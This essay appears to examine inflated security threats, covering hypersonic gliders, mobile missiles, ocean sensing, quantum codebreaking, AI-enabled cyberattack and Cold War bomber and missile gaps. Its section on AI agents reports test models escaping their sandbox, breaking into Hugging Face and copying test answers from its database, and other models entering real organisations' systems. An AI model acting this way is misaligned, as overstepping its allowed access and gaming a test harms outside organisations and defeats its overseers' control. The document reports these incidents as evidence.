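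The result depends partly on which ballistic path the glider is compared with. Depressed trajectories tend to be less accurate, so a defender might reasonably treat the higher path as normal, and the glider does save some time over that path. But a country worried about losing those few minutes already had more reason to worry about submarines than about gliders.

The glider also starts its final dive more slowly than either ballistic warhead. It keeps much of its speed by diving steeply, and can end up faster than a plain warhead on a depressed trajectory, which passes through the thick lower air at a shallow angle. Wright and Tracy later found that a glider apparently has to stay fast throughout its glide to evade current missile defences. Turning slows a glider, so one that swerves a lot becomes easier to hit.

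A low-flying glider stays below the horizon of ground radars until it is within a few hundred kilometres. But the air heats much of its surface to well over 1,000 kelvin, while warheads coasting through space usually stay below 300, so the glider is bright in infrared. Tracy and Wright calculated that the older American warning satellites could see it for the first 19 minutes of a glide that starts at 6 kilometres per second. Newer ones could probably see it for nearly the whole glide, and by the time it became too dim for them, it could turn aside by only about 200 kilometres. These figures rely on public estimates of the satellites' sensitivity. A defender who can see a glider may still not know where it is going, which is a disadvantage compared with facing a ballistic missile.

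The war in Ukraine has tested claims about missiles evading defences, but not claims about intercontinental gliders, which nobody has fired in a war. Vladimir Putin presented the Kinzhal, a ballistic missile launched from an aircraft, in 2018 as able to beat any defence. In May 2023 Ukraine shot one down with a Patriot, an American air defence system. By 2025, however, American and Ukrainian officials were reporting that Russia had made its ballistic missiles manoeuvre late in flight and that Patriots were having trouble stopping them. This strengthens the claim that manoeuvring missiles can get past good defences, but the claim that gliders drastically cut the warning time for an intercontinental attack is as weak as it was in 2021, because gliders are still subject to the same drag.

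### Mobile missile launchers

In *The New Era of Counterforce*, the political scientists Lieber and Press (2017) argue that technology is undermining the two main ways to protect nuclear missiles from a first strike. More accurate weapons can destroy hardened silos, and better remote sensing can find missiles hidden on vehicles or submarines. They conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce capabilities and avoid reducing its nuclear arsenal.

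The argument about silos is strong. The chance that a working warhead destroys a silo is about 1 − 0.5^((R/C)²), where R is the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo and C is the distance from the target within which half of all warheads land. If R and C are equal, the chance is 50 percent. Halving C raises it to 94 percent.

Accuracy does not help against a launcher that has driven away. If a launcher moves at speed *v* for time *t* after a satellite last detected it, it could be anywhere in a circle of area π*v*²*t*². At 50 kilometres per hour for 30 minutes, that is about 1,960 square kilometres. If each warhead destroys any launcher within three kilometres, the attacker would need at least 70 warheads to cover the circle.

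The circle's area grows with the square of the delay, so a faster attack helps a great deal. Cutting the delay to fourteen minutes shrinks the circle to about 430 square kilometres, which 16 warheads could almost cover. But the delay starts at the last sighting, so it includes the time to analyse the image, decide and launch, as well as the missile's flight time.

Roads also help the attacker, because heavy launchers mostly keep to them. If driving distances are 1.3 times straight-line distances and each square kilometre contains 200 metres of road a launcher could use, then after half an hour the launcher would be somewhere on about 230 kilometres of road. In that case, 40 warheads would be enough. Launchers that drive well off-road would reduce this advantage.

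Continuous tracking would make a much bigger difference. If a warhead could receive the launcher's new position two minutes before impact, the launcher would still be somewhere within an area of 9 square kilometres, and one warhead would be enough to destroy it. As far as is publicly known, today's long-range ballistic missiles cannot switch targets after launch. Drones and some cruise missiles can, but they are slower and would have to survive the other side's air defences.

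Sensing has improved since Lieber and Press wrote. A satellite that can see 1,000 kilometres in every direction covers about 3.1 million of the Earth's 510 million square kilometres, so keeping the whole surface in view takes at least 160 satellites, and more once their views overlap. A fleet of spy satellites that size would have been extraordinary in 2017, but since 2024 the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, has launched more than a hundred small ones. The American military also plans to track moving vehicles from space. But a radar satellite can examine only part of the area below it at any moment, so keeping a place in view does not guarantee that it is being examined.

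An attacker hoping to escape retaliation also has to find nearly every launcher at the same time. Suppose it has a 95 percent chance of locating each of 50 launchers, and the errors are independent. The chance of locating all 50 is about 8 percent (0.95⁵⁰), and on average two or three launchers would survive, each with a nuclear missile.

Ordinary traffic also causes false alarms. If software recognises 90 percent of those launchers but also mistakes 1 percent of 10,000 similar trucks for launchers, it will flag 45 launchers and 100 trucks. Decoys would raise the share of false alarms. The country hiding its missiles can also improve its countermeasures while its rival improves its sensors, so better sensors alone do not show that the missiles have become easier to find.

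Evidence from past wars suggests that mobile launchers are hard to find and destroy. In 1991 American and allied aircraft spent weeks hunting Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers, and the US Air Force's survey of the campaign found no indisputable proof that they had destroyed any. Ukraine received its first HIMARS, American rocket launchers mounted on trucks, in June 2022, and outside observers did not confirm the loss of one until March 2024. But the Scud hunt was 35 years ago, and Russia's sensors are weaker than America's. Lieber and Press's argument is most convincing for a country with a few dozen launchers and a poor road network, such as North Korea, and less so for Russia, although Russian leaders might fear an attack on their launchers in a crisis even if it would fail.

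### Submarines in a transparent ocean

Some forecasters expect cheap sensors, underwater drones and artificial intelligence to make the ocean "transparent", so that missile submarines can no longer hide. A sensor network would have to detect quiet submarines, distinguish them from everything else in the sea, and report them fast enough for someone to act.

The number of sensors needed is at least the search area divided by π*d*², where *d* is the range at which a sensor can detect a submarine. Navies keep the real ranges secret. If *d* is five kilometres, watching 5 million square kilometres, about an eighth of the North Atlantic, would take at least 64,000 sensors. If the range is one kilometre, it would take 1.6 million.

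Detecting submarines at longer range is hard. Passive sonar has to pick out a submarine's sound from the noise of waves, ships and animals, and modern missile submarines are very quiet. Active sonar, which sends out pulses and detects their echoes, can reach further but uses more power and reveals its position. A submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, so doubling the range of a magnetic detector takes eight times the sensitivity. More sensitive quantum detectors would help, but they would also pick up more natural magnetic noise.

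The sensors then have to report what they find. Seawater absorbs radio so strongly that even a very low-frequency signal, at 10 kilohertz, loses nearly two thirds of its amplitude every 2.5 metres. Sound travels much further, but it takes eleven minutes to cover 1,000 kilometres and can carry little data over such distances. A sensor can send a buoy to the surface to use radio, but a hostile navy may then find the buoy.

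A sensor that only listens can run for a year on a large battery, since at one watt it uses about 9 kilowatt-hours. Following a submarine is much harder, because the power needed to push a drone through water rises with roughly the cube of its speed. A drone that has to double its speed to keep up drains its battery about eight times as fast.

Even good sensors produce false alarms. If each of the 64,000 sensors gives one a month, the navy running them will get more than 2,000 a day. An old contact is also of little use, because a submarine moving quietly at 9 kilometres per hour could be anywhere within nearly 150,000 square kilometres after a day, by the same formula that applies to trucks.

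Some submarines have been much easier to find. During the Cold War, the United States laid lines of underwater microphones on the seabed and tracked noisy Soviet submarines over great distances. The ocean was fairly transparent to the United States for some years, until the Soviet Union built quieter boats. Narrow waters are also easier to watch. If sensors can detect a submarine five kilometres away, a line of 30 can cover a strait 300 kilometres wide.

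Cheaper drones and better software have made such barriers more practical, and the barriers threaten small submarine fleets most. Britain and France each rely on keeping at least one missile submarine at sea, so a rival that could follow that boat from port would threaten most of the nuclear weapons that might survive a first strike. There is no comparable public evidence that anyone can search the open ocean for submarines, although a navy that could would have good reason to keep it secret.

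### Quantum computers and encryption

Much of the encryption on the internet depends on calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. In RSA, a widely used system, a public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, commonly 2,048 bits long, and anyone who can recover those primes can break the key. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could find the primes far faster than any known method on an ordinary computer. Governments fear that a rival will build such a machine first and read their secrets, including messages the rival has already recorded.

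Quantum computers calculate with qubits, which make frequent errors, so engineers plan to combine many physical qubits into each reliable one. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (Sharma and Lau, 2026) recounts that Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå once estimated that breaking RSA-2048 encryption would take 20 million physical qubits. Gidney later cut the figure to under a million. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) and *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Londe, 2026) reach still lower estimates by assuming other kinds of hardware.

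| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Time | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Qubits on a flat grid |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Qubits on a flat grid |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | About 102,000 | 97 days | Atoms that can be moved during the calculation |
| Londe, October 2026 | About 23,000 | 3.14 days | "Cat" qubits that are free of one of the two main types of error |
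| Sharma and Lau, November 2026 | Under 1 million | 2.7 days | Qubits on a flat grid |

The drop from 20 million qubits to under a million came from better algorithms and error correction, and required no progress in building machines. A claim that a million qubits were enough would have gone well beyond the evidence in 2019, but was a careful estimate six years later.

The lowest figures need more caution because they partly depend on machines that are harder to build. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that a small machine with very demanding specifications may be harder to build than a larger, simpler one. Londe's requirement roughly doubles, to 45,000 qubits, if the error assumed never to happen occurs about once an hour. Ivezic points out in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates* (2026) that even the estimate of a million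 qubits assumes none of them is defective. The 10,000 qubits in the title of Cain and colleagues' paper would break elliptic-curve keys, another common type, but a machine of about that size would need years to break RSA-2048. Several of the paper's authors also work for Oratomic, a company developing this kind of computer.

They acknowledge that existing machines lag far behind. By March 2026, experimenters had run error-corrected operations on up to 500 atomic qubits and had trapped about 6,100 atoms, but had not yet computed with those atoms. According to *Is RSA broken?* (2026), an online tracker, the largest number factored with Shor's method on quantum hardware is 21.

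In 2026, people factored much larger numbers without quantum computers. On 3 September Eric Lu factored an 862-bit number from a public list of RSA challenges, breaking a record that had stood since February 2020, according to PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026). Sixteen days later Stephen Weis factored an 896-bit one. Lu used the AI coding agent Devin and Weis used the AI model Claude, according to Ivezic's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). The agents adapted existing software to run on graphics processors, the chips that also run most AI, and used idle machines. Anyone can check the second result by multiplying the two primes published in Weis's *RSA-896* (2026).

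Weis's calculation took ten days and about 30 years of processor time, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*. The work in the best published method for ordinary computers grows roughly as

exp(1.92 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3))

where *N* is the number to be factored. By that formula, a 1,024-bit key is about 30 times harder than the 896-bit number. It would need roughly 900 processor-years, or about a month on 10,000 processors. Weis said that many organisations with large data centres could now break such keys, and the arithmetic supports this. RSA-2048 is about 35 billion times harder than the 896-bit number, so a million of the same processors would need about a million years.

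That reassurance depends on nobody finding a better method, and it became weaker in December 2026. On 2 December American security agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption protecting the internet. They did not publish the methods or name the systems affected.

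Readers of these announcements have to judge a threat whose details are secret. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and told people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve systems were affected. But Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the National Security Agency (NSA) did not say in its guidance that these systems had been broken. The NSA suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot switch yet, which would make little sense if larger keys gave no protection. The agencies also said that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The public evidence therefore supports replacing old encryption urgently, but not the claim that anyone can already read RSA-2048 traffic.

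The replacements, called post-quantum encryption, are designed to resist quantum computers. In November, however, Anthropic reported a new quantum attack on structured lattices, the mathematics behind several of the American government's post-quantum standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, found that against the current standards the attack needs vastly more computation than known attacks, which are themselves far from feasible. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few. The panel still expected the attack to improve, and advised organisations to keep switching, use the strongest settings they can and make each system easy to replace. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the weaknesses they announced in December do not affect the new standards.

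Of the fears about missiles, submarines and encryption, the fear that quantum computers will break today's encryption has gained the most support since 2019, though none can do so yet. The switch to new encryption has to start long before one can. An American executive order of June 2026 gives government agencies until 2035 to finish switching, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. If an agency uses old encryption in 2034 for a document that must stay secret for 15 years, a rival that records it could do harm with a code-breaking machine built at any time before 2049. Switching early costs money but threatens nobody, so unlike building more missiles, it does not worsen a security dilemma. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years to switch and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

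## Cyberattack: predicted catastrophes and the arrival of capable AI

Physics sets few useful limits on cyberattacks, so the results of past attacks are the best check on predictions about them. In 1991 the security writer Winn Schwartau warned the US Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor", a reference to Japan's surprise attack on the American fleet in 1941. In *Cyber War* (2010), Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism chief, and Robert Knake imagined an attack that kills thousands of Americans within fifteen minutes. In 2012 Defense Secretary Leon Panetta warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", in which attackers might derail trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminate water supplies and shut down power across much of the country.

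In *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (2011), Jerry Brito and Tate Watkins compared such warnings with the case for invading Iraq. Officials said the strongest evidence was secret. The public evidence was mostly of spying, theft and websites knocked offline, and it did not show that hackers could kill thousands of people. Brito and Watkins wanted the government to declassify its evidence before Congress acted on it.

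Sean Lawson argues in *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (2011) that when modern societies lose vital systems, people rarely panic and societies recover better than forecasters expect. He draws on blackouts, natural disasters and the bombing of cities in the Second World War. The 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada, for example, cut power to about 50 million people, and most had it back within two days.

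Thomas Rid's *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012) defined an act of war as potentially lethal, purposeful and political, and argued that no known cyberattack had been all three. Rid classed the attacks as sabotage, espionage or subversion. Sabotage could still ruin a country without killing anyone directly, so the definition does not rule out a catastrophic cyberattack. But it put pressure on people who predicted cyber war to explain how software would cause the violence.

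### What the attacks achieved

Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, proved that code could destroy machinery. The United States and Israel reportedly built it to damage uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz, Iran. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Iran lost about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced them within months, and the political scientist Jon Lindsay points out that its total output of enriched uranium kept growing. The operation apparently took two of the world's most capable intelligence services years to carry out, and at best it delayed one plant.

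NotPetya did far more damage. Russian military intelligence released it in Ukraine in June 2017, and one Ukrainian official estimated that it wiped a tenth of the country's computers. It then spread around the world, costing the shipping company Maersk about $300 million and hitting Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion. Even so, Maersk rebuilt its network in about ten days, and Ukraine did not change its policy towards Russia.

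Russian hackers also cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for up to six hours in December 2015. A year later, they blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a better test, because Russia had every reason to use the cyber weapons it had. About an hour before the invasion, it disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network that Ukraine's army used. Microsoft counted nearly 40 destructive cyberattacks in the following six weeks. But Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment concluded that December that the cyberattacks had contributed little to Russia's military campaign, and that their pace had dropped after the first weeks. Missiles did much more damage, and in November 2022 Ukraine's prime minister said that Russian strikes had disabled almost half of the country's energy system.

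But Ukraine had eight years of practice and a lot of help from Western governments and companies. Russia may also have spared some networks because it expected to capture them. The war is therefore good evidence about well-prepared defenders but weaker evidence about unprepared ones.

### Why destructive attacks were hard to plan, time and repeat

Software meant to wreck machinery has to be designed for that particular machinery, whereas a missile can damage almost any building. The attackers have to get in, learn how the system works, and stay hidden until their leaders want to use the access. In December 2023, hackers cut off service for several days at Kyivstar, a Ukrainian phone company with about 24 million customers. Ukraine's security service said the hackers had been inside the company's network since at least May.

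Defenders update software and replace equipment, often without knowing that anyone has broken in, and these changes can cut off an attacker's hidden access. If a hidden point of access has a 90 percent chance of surviving each month, its chance of still working after six months is 53 percent (0.9⁶). A government that started with 20 of them could expect to have about 11 left if it went to war six months later, and checking which ones still worked would risk exposing them.

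Attacks are also hard to repeat, because defenders study each one and fix the weakness it used. That may be part of why Russia's attacks slowed in 2022.

In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Lennart Maschmeyer argues that attackers must trade off speed, intensity and control. Stuxnet's makers kept a good deal of control but needed years, while NotPetya's makers did enormous damage but lost control of where it spread. Much of the difficulty comes from a shortage of skilled people and time, which AI agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on their own) could relieve.

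### AI agents that left their tests

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure how well they could hack, and the test environment had no direct internet access. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a previously unknown flaw in another company's software and used it to reach the internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test and took the answers from its production database. They also used accounts on four other services.

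Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from a weekend of activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had an earlier warning when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by agents on 27 June, but staff decided the test did not need to stop.

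The news prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, about one in 23,500, in which Anthropic's Claude models entered the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models used basic, well-known methods. In one run, malicious software that a model had published online ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

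The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest, Opus 4.7, recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on, while the newest stopped. Anthropic warns against concluding much from three incidents. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during tests that summer, and that basic methods were enough in most of these cases.

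These incidents weaken the sceptics' argument that attacks need scarce experts and long preparation. OpenAI's models improvised an attack on a company that nobody had told them to target. The Anthropic incidents suggest that many organisations are so poorly defended that attackers hardly need skill. But breaking in is only the first part of a destructive attack. The models were looking for test answers, and they took data and passwords but did not try to damage or disable anything.

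### What official tests measure

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks for them to attack. One of these, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it.

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave any route open. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run on this range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, and that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Luck is a poor explanation, because a model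 with a true success rate below 78 percent would have less than a 5 percent chance of succeeding twelve times in a row.

However, the conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and no security team was watching the network. The results therefore do not show that the models could break into well-defended companies in general.

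Real networks are also not always harder to break into than simulated ones. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy but was one of the models that broke into Hugging Face. A more capable model helped it in the break-in, and Hugging Face's security team caught the models only after they had got in.

Developers can monitor the use of a closed model and block dangerous requests, but not once a model's weights are open and anyone can download and run it. The delay before open-weight models catch up therefore gives defenders time to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the delay at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The research group Epoch AI estimated six to seven months in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model at the time, China's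 GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They caution that some scores rest on only a few tests.

Reassuring results can go out of date within this delay. In July, British and American government testers gave Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, an overall score of 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, became available to download in November. AISI found that the new model matched Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June and restricts access to, on AISI's newer ranges (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

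Kimi succeeded in three of ten attempts on one of those ranges and Mythos 5 in two, too few successes to rank them. Neither solved Zero Energy. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42 and that Kimi did not refuse any of the tasks.

### More attacks or a decisive one

For most of 2026, the number of real attacks did not reflect the rise in AI's measured skill. In September, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was warning that AI would help attackers more than defenders, but nobody had yet seen attacks increase in step with the record numbers of software fixes. Experts still had not seen a matching rise in early November, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had observed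 "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that none of the weaknesses the attackers used were new, and that they were using old methods faster, more persistently and at lower cost.

More frequent cyberattacks can do a lot of harm, but they don't support the older claim that a cyberattack alone could defeat a country. Defeating a country that way would require many vital systems to fail at once, at a time the attacker chose, and for long enough to force the government to give in.

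Cheap attempts help an attacker break into more systems much more than they help it break into a particular one. At $50 each, $1 million would pay for 20,000 attempts. Even if real defences cut the success rate to one in 1,000, about 20 would succeed. A criminal gang may not care which 20 victims it gets, but a government that wants a rival's power grid to fail as an invasion begins has to break into particular systems, damage the equipment and keep engineers from repairing it.

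In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Most of the affected organisations recovered within days, which gives some idea of how societies cope when many computers fail together. But nobody was erasing their data or interfering with the repairs, so the disruption from a deliberate attack could last much longer.

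Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, has argued that the alarm is still overdone. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of it. Lambert argued in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine, because GLM-5.3 had reached about the same level and anyone had been able to download it for over a month, with little public evidence of unusual harm. Reports of critical software flaws then surged in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stands by his argument but admits to being nervous about it.

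A month without disaster was weak evidence, because criminals need time to adopt new tools, and the NCSC reported its rise in attacks a few weeks later. GLM-5.3 also scored five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch's index. Still, Lambert is right that finding a flaw is only one step towards doing harm, and that defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws.

It is not yet clear whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) set AI agents against each other in hacking contests. Defending agents succeeded 23.9 percent of the time when they also had to keep services running, and 15.2 percent when they had to prevent every intrusion. Neither rate differed significantly from the attackers'. The experiment may have been too small to detect a difference, and it took place before the large jumps in AI ability in 2026. Outside a contest, defenders have more to lose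 from a mistake. An attacker whose agent crashes a machine can try another, but a defender whose agent crashes a hospital's records system has caused the kind of harm the agent was meant to prevent.

The best reason to distrust past scepticism is that much of its evidence comes from a time when human experts had to run every attack. Losing access after six months matters less to an attacker if an AI agent can regain it in an afternoon. An attacker who can come back the next day with a different method might also wear down the repair crews on whom Lawson's argument depends. Brito and Watkins could fairly complain in 2011 that officials offered little public evidence, but in 2026 governments publish test results and companies describe real intrusions.

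But those tests and intrusions mostly involve office networks and online services, not power stations or water works, and nobody has publicly shown an AI agent doing what Stuxnet did. The evidence supports expecting many more break-ins, some of them very costly, and spending more on defence and recovery, but not planning for a country to collapse under cyberattack alone. An intrusion into something as sensitive as nuclear command could still be dangerous without any wider collapse. The head of the NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, according to NCSC's *Cyber chief*, but such attacks could easily happen without causing anything like a cyber Pearl Harbor.

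## Arms programmes built on mistaken estimates

New weapons, unlike better protection against cyberattack, may lead a rival to build weapons of its own. As the rival builds them, an estimate that was far too high when a government made it can become more accurate every year.

### A simple arms race model

Between the world wars the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson described arms races with a pair of equations. Adding one factor to them shows what exaggeration does. Let *x* and *y* be the sizes of two rivals' forces, which change at the rates

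*x*′ = *kmy* − *ax* + *g*

*y*′ = *kmx* − *ay* + *g*

Here *k* is how strongly each side responds to the other's forces, *a* is how strongly cost holds down its own forces, and *g* is how much it would arm if the rival had no forces. The added factor, *m*, is each side's estimate of the rival's forces divided by their true size, so *m* is 1 when the estimate is accurate and 1.5 when it is 50 percent too high.

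If *a* = 1, *k* = 0.5 and *g* = 10 for both sides, their forces stop changing when each equals *g* ÷ (*a* − *km*). With accurate estimates (*m* = 1), each side settles at 20. If both overestimate by 50 percent (*m* = 1.5), each settles at 40, twice as high. At *m* = 2 the forces never settle, and two rivals with equal forces each add 10 units per period indefinitely.

An overestimate by one side is enough to increase both sides' arsenals. If one side overestimates its rival's arsenal by half and the rival estimates accurately, the first settles at 28 weapons and the second at 24. The accurate side then has a fifth more weapons than it would have had without the other's mistake, and the mistaken side can cite them as proof that its worry was justified.

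If the mistaken side corrects its estimate, both sides in the model gradually return to 20. Real governments rarely scrap new missiles so readily. The model leaves out time, but weapons take years to build, and governments respond more to forecasts than to current forces. It assumes that each side responds with the same kind of weapon, but a government might build something different or decide that no response is worth the money. It omits the armed services and companies that want a weapon whatever the rival does. It also treats *m* as fixed, although the same country can overestimate a rival in one decade and underestimate it in the next.

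### The German and Soviet atomic bombs

The United States responded to the feared German bomb with the Manhattan Project, which took 0.4 percent of American GDP in its peak year, according to Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022). The Allies also attacked the Norwegian plant that made heavy water, a material for reactors, with three commando raids and 140 bombers, and American scientists drew up a plan to kidnap Heisenberg. *Book Review Roundtable*, by Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues, recounts these operations in a review of Houghton's history of American atomic intelligence.

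German officials concluded in June 1942 that a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, so Germany never tried to match the American programme. The Soviet Union did, spying on the Manhattan Project and testing its own bomb in August 1949. Well before that test, the Alsos Mission, a team that followed the Allied armies looking for German nuclear scientists, had found how little Germany had done. Work in the United States continued at the same pace, but American policymakers now justified it by the possibility of a hostile Soviet Union.

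American officials underestimated how soon the Soviets could build an atomic bomb. On 1 July 1949, two months before the first Soviet test, the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union could not build one before the middle of 1951. Even after American aircraft had collected radioactive particles from the explosion, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson at first refused to believe that the Soviets had tested a bomb.

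Houghton blames the poor estimate on the break-up of the centralised wartime intelligence effort, but the reviewers disagree. Timothy McDonnell answers that Americans learned the truth about Germany by invading it and questioning its scientists, which they could not do in the Soviet Union. Nancy Gallagher adds that several scientists and diplomats said in 1945 that a Soviet test was possible by 1949, but officials who wanted to keep the American monopoly excluded them.

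Gallagher also argues that this underestimate fed the arms race. In 1946 Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan for international control of atomic energy. He believed that the United States would find an "antidote" to nuclear weapons before the Soviet Union could test one, so he saw no reason to offer terms that Moscow might accept. Stalin may well have refused any terms, but negotiators who expected a Soviet bomb within three years would have had a much stronger reason to seek an agreement.

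In January 1950 President Truman decided to develop the hydrogen bomb. Shock at the Soviet test is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Truman had asked for a study of speeding up the atomic programme in July 1949, before the test. Those who carried out the study called the speed-up an extension of existing plans, but they also wrote that the Soviet explosion had made their proposals more urgent. McDonnell's conclusion that the test was not among the causes of the hydrogen bomb decision therefore seems too strong.

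### The bomber gap

At an air show in July 1955, the Soviet air force flew the same ten long-range bombers past the reviewing stand six times, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012), a blog about nuclear weapons. American analysts extrapolated production rates from what observers had seen, and between 1954 and 1957 they forecast hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers. Belfield puts the true number of M-4s, the new Soviet jet bomber, at about 30 in 1956, and only 93 were ever built. Meanwhile, the American bomber fleet grew to more than 2,500.

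The bomber estimate came down fairly quickly. U-2 spy planes photographed Soviet bomber bases, and the pictures allowed the White House to refuse Air Force requests for more B-52s. John Eisenhower, in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, told a fellow White House aide that the bomber estimates were falling year after year. By 1958 the agencies thought the Soviet Union had probably decided against a rapid build-up of its existing heavy bombers. It was putting its main effort into missiles. It also built air defences against the American bombers, and American analysts would later misread those defences.

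### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Khrushchev announced in February 1959 that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs. That June, two senior CIA analysts assessing Soviet statements accepted this as fact.

*Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's collection of CIA histories and declassified documents, includes both the forecasts the agencies approved in February 1960 and the numbers analysts later established.

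| Date | Actual Soviet ICBM launchers | Main forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

Some evidence against a large Soviet ICBM force already existed. A panel of outside experts had expected the Soviet Union to test its ICBM 30 to 40 times by the summer of 1959, but counted only 25 tests and concluded that the programme was not rushed. CIA analysts estimated from American experience that 500 missiles might need as many as 500,000 construction workers, and saw no sign of such an effort. By April 1960 a working group had reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed one, the test range. The Air Force replied that the agencies were missing the evidence, and nobody could prove otherwise because U-2s had not flown over large parts of the Soviet Union.

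The analysts' central mistake was to assume that the Soviet Union would deploy its first ICBM in large numbers. The assumption was understandable, since the Soviets kept testing it, but the missile was so cumbersome that Soviet leaders decided to field only a few and wait for a better model.

Institutional interest also mattered. In the next estimate, later in 1960, the Air Force forecast about 200 Soviet ICBM launchers by mid-1961 and the Army and Navy about 50, with the CIA in between. Bird and Bird find it unsurprising that the service most likely to benefit gave the highest figures. But the Army and Navy, which had no wish to help the Air Force buy missiles, still forecast more than ten times the true number. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence and produced more accurate estimates, which suggests that the Americans' assumptions were at fault as well as their information.

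The information improved in August 1960, when the first fully successful Corona spy satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. That September, in *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), the agencies cut their figure for current launchers to between 10 and 25 and forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963, a range that included the true figure of 91.

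The Air Force dissented again, estimating that the Soviets had about 50 launchers and would have 250 by mid-1963. One of its four main reasons was that aggressive Soviet foreign policy "indicates a substantial ICBM capability". This is close to the circular reasoning that Kaufmann lists as a sign of threat inflation.

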